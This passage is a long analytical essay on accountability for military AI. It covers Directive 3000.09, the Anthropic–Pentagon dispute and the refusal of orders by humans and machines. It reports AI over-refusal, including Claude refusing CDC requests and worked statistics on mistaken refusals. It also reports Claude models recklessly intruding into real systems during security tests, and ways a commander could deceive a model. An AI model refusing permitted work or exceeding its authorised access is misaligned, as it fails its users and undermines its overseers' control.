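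The memorandum also requires an annual review of Directive 3000.09. The 90-day deadline for the first update passed on 3 September 2026. In early December, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have written a new one and withheld it, as it did with its revised targeting manual. Horowitz told NOTUS that possible changes did not worry him much, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by writing into law that humans have a central role in decisions to use force.

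### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do something like that in June 2026, in its draft National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and explain in more detail what human judgement requires. Systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, and they would need a fail-safe that returns them to manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

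If applied strictly, the supervision requirement would go well beyond the directive. It would rule out a drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming has cut its radio link, because no operator could stop it. The committee probably did not intend this, because it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The records could matter more, because after a strike like the one on the school, investigators need to know which database supplied the label, how the software ranked the site, and what the officer saw before she approved it. Without records, everyone involved can plausibly blame someone else. The House Armed Services Committee's draft, also from June, was less demanding. It required the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updated the directive, but left more of the detail to the department.

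On 8 December the House committee released what Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, called the final version of the bill. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released versions that day and still disagreed on some points. The bill was therefore not yet law. Provisions drafted by committees often change or disappear before a defence bill passes, so the June drafts are better evidence of what the two committees wanted than of what the Pentagon will have to do.

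The Pentagon is preparing its Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. According to Vincent, officials want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but the planners wrote that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

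Having one prominent commander for autonomous weapons might make it clearer who answers for them, but it could also divide the responsibility. The Senate committee's draft recommends a similar command that would train forces and write doctrine, while the other commands would use its weapons. One general would decide how the drones behave and how crews learn to use them, and a general in another headquarters would send them to attack. If a drone killed the wrong people, each could blame the other.

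### Who answers for what nobody foresaw

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a more basic problem, which he called a responsibility gap. He argued that people hold an operator responsible for a machine because she controls it and can predict what it will do. If the machine changes its behaviour by learning, neither its operator nor its maker can fully predict it, and it would be unjust to blame them for what it does.

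Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and the commander did not order the attack. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

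The usual reply is that commanders already answer for things they cannot fully foresee. An artillery officer does not know where each shell will land, but she knows how widely shells scatter, and she is to blame if she fires when a hospital is within the area they may hit. The same reasoning applies to a drone with a known error rate. Suppose tests show that it picks the wrong target in 2% of attacks. A commander who sends it on 100 attacks should expect about two errors, and if errors are independent, the chance of none is 0.98^100, or about 13%. She can know that some attacks will probably go wrong, even though she cannot know which. If she uses the drone in a crowded town, she has chosen to accept the deaths those errors are likely to cause.

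Directive 3000.09 takes the same approach. Designers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but the directive explicitly does not require the lowest possible risk. Someone therefore has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, and that person can be held responsible for the decision.

This reply seems right for weapons that behave in battle much as they did in tests. It works less well if the enemy finds a way to fool the classifier, or if a software update suddenly changes the error rate. The directive deals with this by requiring more tests after changes, and a commander can fairly be blamed for using a weapon in untested conditions. But much then depends on the testers. The Senate draft would give an important part of the work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, and Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding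 by two-thirds.

Existing law also makes it hard to convict a commander for a drone's unlawful attack. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But a drone cannot commit a crime, because a crime generally requires a guilty mind, so prosecutors would have to prove that the commander committed one herself. That usually means proving intent and knowledge, and evidence of a 2% error rate will seldom be enough. A state may owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty, but the commander does not have to pay it.

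Human error can leave the same responsibility gap. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members, with penalties including reprimands and removal from command, but prosecuted nobody. Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, explained that people typically reserve the label "war crime" for intentional acts. Kunduz weakens the claim that autonomous machines create the gap. It also suggests that commanders face lighter consequences for fatal mistakes than defenders of the current system tend to imply.

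When the commander orders the destruction of the bakery, she is clearly responsible, since everyone knows who gave the order. The difficulty is finding somebody who will hold her to account, especially if her superiors told her to do it.

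## The view that restraint should be built into the machine or kept by its maker

If the commander's superiors will not stop her, the people who made her software still might. They could build it to refuse to help bomb the bakery, or sell it to her army on condition that nobody uses it that way. These limits would be in place before she gave the order. They would also move some power over the strike from officers to unelected engineers and company executives.

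### A check before each shot

Ronald Arkin described his ethical governor most fully in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. Suppose a drone's software proposes to fire at the rocket launcher beside the bakery. The governor blocks the shot by default. It checks that the shot breaks none of the prohibitions that programmers have coded from the law of war, such as a ban on hitting hospitals, and that the drone's orders call for it. Then it estimates the civilian harm from different weapons, aiming points and release positions, and looks for a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable harm.

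In simplified form, the drone may fire only if V = 0, R ≥ 1 and H ≤ L. V is the number of prohibitions the shot would violate, R is the number of orders that call for it, H is the expected civilian harm, and L is the most harm acceptable for a target of that importance.

Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld permission to attack because its rules protected cemeteries. The prototype assumed that these people were fighters, but a real drone would have to identify them.

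Proportionality is hard to code because, although software can estimate H, an official has to set L before anyone knows about the bakery. Programmers could make L depend on circumstances, such as whether the launcher is loaded, what it is aimed at, and whether a patrol could capture it later. But ten such yes-or-no facts produce 2^10, or 1,024, situations, and officials would have to agree on a limit for each. The most important fact might still be one that nobody listed. A system could instead learn L from commanders' past decisions, but it would learn from their bad decisions too.

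Arkin's argument required robots to behave better than soldiers, not perfectly. He thought they eventually could, partly because a robot does not have to shoot first to save its own life. That could plausibly prevent shootings caused by panic, but it does little about a wrongful order that has been authorised. Arkin's design let human operators overrule the governor when it blocked a strike, and it recorded who took responsibility. The commander could therefore still carry out her strike, though the record would give prosecutors better evidence against her.

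### Models trained to refuse

Language models allow less rigid restraint because they can read an order, the facts and the relevant law together. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws even when the person they work for tells them to. They called an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". They thought the law could impose duties on AI agents without treating them as persons. They were especially concerned about agents doing government work, where human officials can now refuse an illegal order and courts can punish those who don't.

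This proposal partly answers the complaint about unelected engineers, because legislatures and treaties would supply the rules, but somebody still has to interpret them. If the commander's lawyer writes that the bakery is a lawful target because enemy soldiers buy bread there, the model must either defer and help destroy it or overrule a military lawyer on a question that experts may dispute. A law-following model would also carry out lawful but cruel orders, such as shooting the soldier bathing in the river.

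Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants its models to have values as well as rules. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, it compared Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and told it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request came from Anthropic. This reasoning is very close to the argument from lost refusal. Anthropic included a few absolute prohibitions but mostly asked Claude to weigh considerations case by case. It also told Claude to object openly, as a conscientious objector would, and not to use sabotage or deceit to resist correction or shutdown.

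Anthropic wrote that the constitution covers its general-access models and does not fully fit some specialised ones, so the public can't tell from the constitution alone how a military version would respond to the order to destroy the bakery.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

A maker can also forbid certain uses by contract while leaving the model willing to carry them out. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the main attempt to do this. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but it ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

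In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering the department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Liang read the order as implying that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

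Its reasons for the two exceptions were different. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. More reliable models could remove that objection. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. This argument would still apply to a model that never made a mistake, perhaps more strongly.

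Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

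Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

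According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, OpenAI had already made its own deal, within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. OpenAI published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). These terms let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. They also bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

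The clause on weapons rules out little, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. OpenAI put more trust in technical arrangements. It kept its models on cloud servers, ran its own safety software there and involved staff with security clearances. Amodei reportedly told his employees that the agreed "safety layer" was "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal. If the arrangements work as OpenAI described them, OpenAI kept more practical ability to block a use than Anthropic did, even though OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting a veto.

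### Two courts

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company filed cases in two courts on 9 March, as Beck (2026) reported in *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In San Francisco, Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She delayed it for seven days to let the government appeal, which it did on 2 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

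In the final rulings, Lin decided for Anthropic on 27 August, and a month later the D.C. Circuit decided for the Pentagon, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Lin, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk, in the law's words | "an adversary" | "any person" |
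| Why Hegseth acted, in the court's view | To punish the company for criticising the government | Because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Facts the court stressed | Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it | Built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

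The wording of the two laws may explain part of the difference, since it is easier to call an American supplier "any person" than "an adversary". The courts also focused on different kinds of restraint. The limits on weapons and surveillance in Claude Gov's usage policy were promises by the customer, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A monitoring program in Claude Gov scored users' requests, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to what Anthropic trains into the model. Before Lin, the government repeatedly cited an incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

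The government was expected to appeal against Lin's August ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). In early September Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). On 13 October the company asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 law.

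### The case against a veto

The government's objection is serious, whatever a court decides about its motives. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to pay for a war, but neither can dismiss the directors of a software company for a bad decision about a battle. People who admire Anthropic's two exceptions might object to how other firms used the same power. A company with large sales in a hostile country, for example, could forbid the use of its models to defend that country's neighbours.

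A model's built-in restraints might also endanger troops in action. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. Suppose the launcher is about to fire on the barracks where 300 soldiers are asleep, and staff ask a model for the launcher's exact position. If the model wrongly treats the request as one to help kill the people queuing at the bakery and refuses, soldiers may die while the staff try to change its answer.

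If wrongful orders are rare, most of the orders that even a fairly accurate model refuses will be lawful. Suppose one order in 10,000 is wrongful, and the model refuses 90% of wrongful orders and only 1% of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it will refuse nine of the ten wrongful ones and about 1,000 lawful ones, so more than 99% of its refusals will be mistakes. Staff would soon ignore the refusals or ask for a version that never refuses. A model's mistakes can also have wider effects than a soldier's. A gunner who wrongly refuses to fire affects one gun, while a flaw in a model affects every headquarters that uses it.

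These numbers are much less damaging if a refusal isn't final. The software could send each refused request to a duty officer outside the commander's chain of command, who could approve it within a minute. The 1,000 mistakes would then usually cause only a short delay, though in a rocket attack even a minute may be too long. The nine wrongful orders would reach somebody who could stop them. The model would flag requests, and an officer appointed by the state would hold the veto.

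Testing could also find many wrongful refusals before a war. But government lawyers told Lin that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like physical equipment, according to Huamani. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three appeal judges had similar worries at the hearing in May. Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". The worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than others in this respect.

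### What a supplier may refuse

The charge that Anthropic held a veto is weaker than the general objection. Lin found that the company had no access to models it had delivered, and that the models cannot change on their own. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its contractors would test before using. If a use breached the contract, Anthropic could not stop it as it happened and might never learn of it.

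The best evidence for a veto is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A rule like that would be intolerable during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the government identified nothing the company had done to stop it. Still, the D.C. Circuit thought the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

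Anthropic's simplest reply is that a supplier may decline to sell what it thinks is unreliable. A parachute maker that won't approve its product for jumps below 100 metres has no veto over airborne operations. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who supported the government in the Washington case, accepted that a company may "decline its business". But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objected to letting a supplier that the armed forces depend on keep control over lawful military uses.

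Thayer's distinction is useful. The parachute maker declines to vouch for low jumps, and the army can still order them at its own risk. Anthropic went further and forbade the use in its contract. That seems defensible if both sides agree to the terms beforehand and the army has time to find an alternative. A company that withdrew an essential system halfway through a war would be much harder to defend, and the June 2026 memorandum is meant to prevent that. The reply also fits the weapons exception better than the surveillance one, because Anthropic's main concern about surveillance was that Claude might do it too well.

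These conditions help the armed forces more than the people at the bakery. An army with time to find another supplier can find one that sets no limits, and OpenAI's deal came within hours. A company's refusal offers lasting protection only if its rivals refuse too or its product is much better than theirs. If its product is much better, the government has a stronger reason to complain that it depends on a private firm.

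### Whether a model's own restraint holds

The army could keep a model trained to refuse, and the model might still fail to refuse when it should. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

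Four incidents are too few to show how often such failures happen, and they occurred in tests where the models had been told to attack computer systems. But the restraint failed even though nobody had removed the models' training or set out to deceive them. It is easier to defeat when a commander deceives the model deliberately. She can enter the bakery in the database as an ammunition store, or tell the model that the strike is an exercise. She can also split the work, so that the model only converts coordinates or schedules an aircraft and never sees an order that looks wrong. A human crew can be fooled in the same ways, although one of them may have seen the queue or know the town.

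Developers could train models to be more suspicious, which would probably catch more of these tricks but would also make the models doubt honest orders more often. Real targets often look odd, and a model that paused to check whether the rocket attack on the barracks was genuine would be doing what Katsas feared.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well models will follow it. The company planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

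Microsoft and Anthropic differ in emphasis, since Claude's constitution also gives human oversight priority over the model's other values. But Anthropic hopes the model will sometimes recognise a wrongful request and decline it, while Microsoft's ranking relies more on the people in charge. That ranking helps guard against error, and a model that followed it faithfully might have stopped before breaking into anyone's systems, but it would not protect the bakery from the commander.

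## Whether people in the chain of command really act as a moral check

The argument from lost refusal assumes that some of the people replaced by software would have refused a wrongful order. If hardly anyone refuses, replacing them removes little protection, and critics of military AI lose one of their best arguments.

Cases in which someone held back are stronger evidence of a moral check when the person objected to the order than when they doubted the facts. An officer who notices that the "launcher" outside a bakery is really a bread van protects the people queuing there from an error. Another officer might know that the information is correct and still refuse to bomb a bakery to starve a town, which protects the town from the commander. Better sensors could do the first officer's job but not the second's. Two of the most famous stories of the Cold War are mainly about doubting the facts,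 so they are weaker evidence for the power of conscience than they seem.

### Petrov and the false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker near Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was watching for American missile launches. He told the BBC that a red screen showed the word "launch" and that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest" (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). The system then reported four more launches, and the alert changed to "missile strike". Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the likely cause as sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana.

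Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) lists three: a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense year, a real one would have involved far more than five missiles, and the new satellites were not yet reliable. The satellites' visual picture also showed no launch, and Petrov found it suspicious that the alert had passed nearly 30 separate checks so cleanly. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50.

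These are all reasons to think that no attack was under way, and would not have justified concealing a real one. But Petrov also gave a moral reason. In GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he recalled telling himself that he would not cause a third world war, and that the people across the ocean were like him. He was not a pacifist, and thought the idea of a pacifist soldier absurd.

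Both explanations can be true. With the odds at 50-50, he could not decide what to report from the evidence alone, so he had to judge which mistake would be worse. A computer can make that comparison too, but only if somebody has decided beforehand how bad each mistake would be.

Petrov probably did not prevent a war by himself. At least three command centres stood above his, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), and Podvig thinks the alarm had already reached the General Staff automatically. The leadership would at most have sent a preliminary command, which makes it possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Documents on Soviet incidents are scarce, so this account depends heavily on memoirs and interviews, but it is more convincing than the popular version, in which Petrov alone prevented a launch.

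In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, and that the others recognised the order as a mistake. American officers also recognised false alarms in 1979 and 1980. People who know their equipment seem to be good at catching warnings and orders that make no sense.

However, operators may be good at recognising false alarms partly because their equipment is bad. Soviet operators dismissed false alarms more readily because they knew how often the system failed. People using software that is right 99 times out of 100 get much less practice in doubting it, and automation bias may make them even less likely to question it.

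### What happened on the submarine B-59

Vasili Arkhipov's story is harder to establish. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine, captained by Valentin Savitsky, carried one nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of its brigade, was also aboard.

The best-known account is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, by the head of the submarine's radio intercept team. The air was nearly unbreathable, the temperature was at least 45°C, and depth charges were exploding beside the hull. Savitsky couldn't reach Moscow and thought war might have begun. He ordered the torpedo made ready, but after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, he decided to surface instead.

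Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, recorded by the National Security Archive (2022), searchlights and gunfire from American forces convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him down.

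Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed that exchange. Arkhipov's only public statement, in 1997, did not mention his own role. The usual claim that Savitsky needed the consent of the two other senior officers is also disputed. Peace News treats this rule as established, while National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) calls the exact details controversial.

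Arkhipov did not refuse an order from above in either version. If Ketov was right, Arkhipov corrected a frightened colleague's factual mistake, and a blocked stairway helped him do so. In Orlov's version, he helped to talk an exhausted man out of a terrible decision. That is closer to moral judgement, but nobody recorded what Arkhipov said.

### One pilot at My Lai

Hugh Thompson saved lives at My Lai by refusing, on moral grounds, to stand by. On 16 March 1968 he was flying a reconnaissance helicopter over the Vietnamese village when he and his two crewmen saw American soldiers shooting unarmed civilians. *Meet the Soldier Who Prevented More Killings During the My Lai Massacre* recounts that he landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to cover him while he confronted the troops. The crew trained their machine guns on the Americans while he rescued the villagers,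 according to Americans Who Tell the Truth's *Hugh Thompson Jr*.

The conduct of the other soldiers supports the opposite view. About 100 men of Company C entered the village and met no enemy fire, according to War History Online's *Hugh Thompson Jr. saved the lives of innocent civilians*. Lieutenant William Calley's platoon herded 70 to 80 villagers into an irrigation ditch and killed them. A few soldiers refused. Robert Maples and James Dursi testified that they would not fire when Calley told them to, but other men fired instead.

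That is a problem for the earlier coup calculation, which assumed that one refusal would stop the plot. A refusal protects the victims only if the person refusing is hard to replace or can physically intervene. Thompson could physically intervene because he had a helicopter and guns, and he did not answer to Calley.

The officers above them were a poor check too. Thompson reported the killings, but the investigation that followed produced a two-page memo concluding that artillery and gunships had probably killed 20 civilians, according to ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969*. Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report* outlines the Army's later and much fuller inquiry, which examined the suppression of information at company, task force and brigade level. Courts martial convicted only Calley, who was free after three and a half years.

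### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, began laboratory experiments to measure obedience. Each participant believed he was helping to study learning. He had to give another volunteer a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer, using 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The other volunteer was an actor, and the shocks were fake. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

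In the study Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts, even though the actor had pounded on the wall at 300 volts and then stopped answering. Milgram's later variations, described in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, are more useful here because they show what changed the result.

| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Actor in another room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
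| Actor in the same room | 40% |
| Participant had to press the actor's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gave his instructions by telephone | about 20% |
| Two other "teachers", also actors, refused to go on | 10% |
| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant did a supporting task | about 93% |

A staff officer who checks coordinates or confirms a label is in much the same position as the participants in the last row. She contributes to the killing, but somebody else carries it out far away.

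The psychologist Gina Perry listened to recordings of Milgram's experiments and found that the experimenter often went beyond his script to keep people going. In 2020 she and her colleagues reanalysed unpublished data and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so the headline figure probably overstates how many people would knowingly hurt someone. Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argued that participants continued because they believed in the science, not because they were following orders. The experimenter's last prompt, the one most like an order, worked badly in later research. However, when Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in a 2009 study, 70% of participants were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's.

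None of these participants was a soldier, and none risked prison by walking out. But the figures can show why even fairly obedient people might be worth keeping in the chain of command. Suppose an order takes effect only if five people each do their part, and they decide independently. If each has a 65% chance of obeying, the chance that all five obey is 0.65^5, or about 12%. If each has a 92.5% chance, as in the supporting role, the chance that all five obey is about 68%. Long chains can therefore stop many wrongful orders even if most people in them would obey, provided that nobody can replace anyone who refuses. People rarely decide independently, though, and the row with the two rebels suggests that refusal can spread.

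### The officer who asked beforehand

Armed forces also choose who will be in the chain. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had rescued downed airmen in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles when he asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, Hering said he had assumed that checks existed to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

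The Air Force pulled Hering out of training. At his appeal hearing, it said he had no "need to know" how to tell whether a launch order was lawful, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. He lost his appeals, left the Air Force and became a truck driver.

Hering had not refused any order, and he was willing to carry out a lawful one. The Air Force's reasoning is understandable, because an enemy might doubt that the missiles would ever be launched if crews might stop to debate an order. But a force that removes people for asking such questions will have fewer refusals than if it had kept them. In a job like that, a machine would replace a moral check that the institution had already tried to remove.

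### Whether a machine could be more humane

Ronald Arkin based his case that robots could behave better than soldiers partly on a US Army mental health survey, the first to ask troops in Iraq about ethics. The survey team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006 (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*).

JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reported that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines surveyed agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. More than 40% of each group would allow torture to save a comrade's life, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. About one in ten admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging property. This is hard to reconcile with an official's assurance,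 in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, that troops had not acted on such thoughts.

The survey also asked whether soldiers would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) put the share who would at 44%, while HuffPost had reported a little more than half. Either figure suggests that a commander could expect many soldiers to stay silent. But officials told HuffPost that the survey sampled the units with the most combat, so its figures probably don't describe the whole Army.

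Arkin is probably right about abuse committed in anger, since a robot does not mistreat people because a friend has died. However, much of the survey measured the conduct of troops who met civilians face to face, while targeting software mostly replaces analysts who never meet them. The survey provides little evidence of how often those analysts would object to a wrongful order.

Soldiers can also improve with training. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade in Iraq whose leaders held discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about film scenes such as the village search in *Platoon*. The share of surveyed soldiers who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% before the training to 59% about three months afterwards, and the share who admitted damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5%. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and some soldiers may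 have learned which answers their officers wanted. Still, a fair comparison between soldiers and a robot that doesn't exist yet would at least assume that the soldiers are well trained.

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, think that people who must approve a machine's recommendations very quickly will bundle decisions together or give them little scrutiny. An AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might therefore choose more compassionately than a leader whose AI only advises. They cite research in which people judged job applicants to be less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. If people also see targets selected by an algorithm as less human, a machine's advice could make the person who receives it a weaker moral check.

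That evidence is thin because it concerns job applicants rather than people who might be bombed. The argument is still plausible for an officer approving her fiftieth strike of the night. Software that gave heavy weight to the lives of the four to six people beside the launcher might spare them when she would not. But it would not protect them if the commander could set that weight to zero. An army could also improve the officer's judgement by giving her fewer strikes to approve.

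### What refusal takes

Time, information and discretion mattered in nearly all these cases. Petrov had no fixed deadline, he had a picture to compare with the computer's output, and it was his job to make the assessment. Arkhipov held the same rank as the captain. Thompson could see the whole scene from the air, and nobody had ordered him to shoot. A missile crew has a valid code, very little time and no knowledge of why the order was given, which is why Hering wanted an answer in advance. An analyst with a strong conscience is in a similar position if she sees only the bakery's coordinates.

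Famous cases cannot show how often people refuse wrongful orders, because hardly anyone writes about the officers who went along. To measure this, armies would have to count both the wrongful orders that people carried out and those they refused, but many refusals leave no record because the person stalls, loses a form or calls in sick. The consciences of a commander's staff may have their largest effect by deterring her from giving wrongful orders, which may also be the hardest effect to count. For example, she might never order her troops to destroy a bakery because she expects her staff to object.

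An army could measure part of this with an exercise. It could give several targeting teams the same batch of simulated strikes, including a few plainly unlawful ones, and let only some teams use decision-support software. Observers would record who objected, on what grounds, and whether the objection stopped the strike. They could then give the same orders to a model trained to refuse. The teams could not be told the purpose beforehand, and a simulated strike puts less pressure on them than a real one, so some criticisms of Milgram's experiments would apply here too. The results would still be better evidence than stories about a few remarkable men.

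## What meaningful human control requires of targeting and decision-support systems

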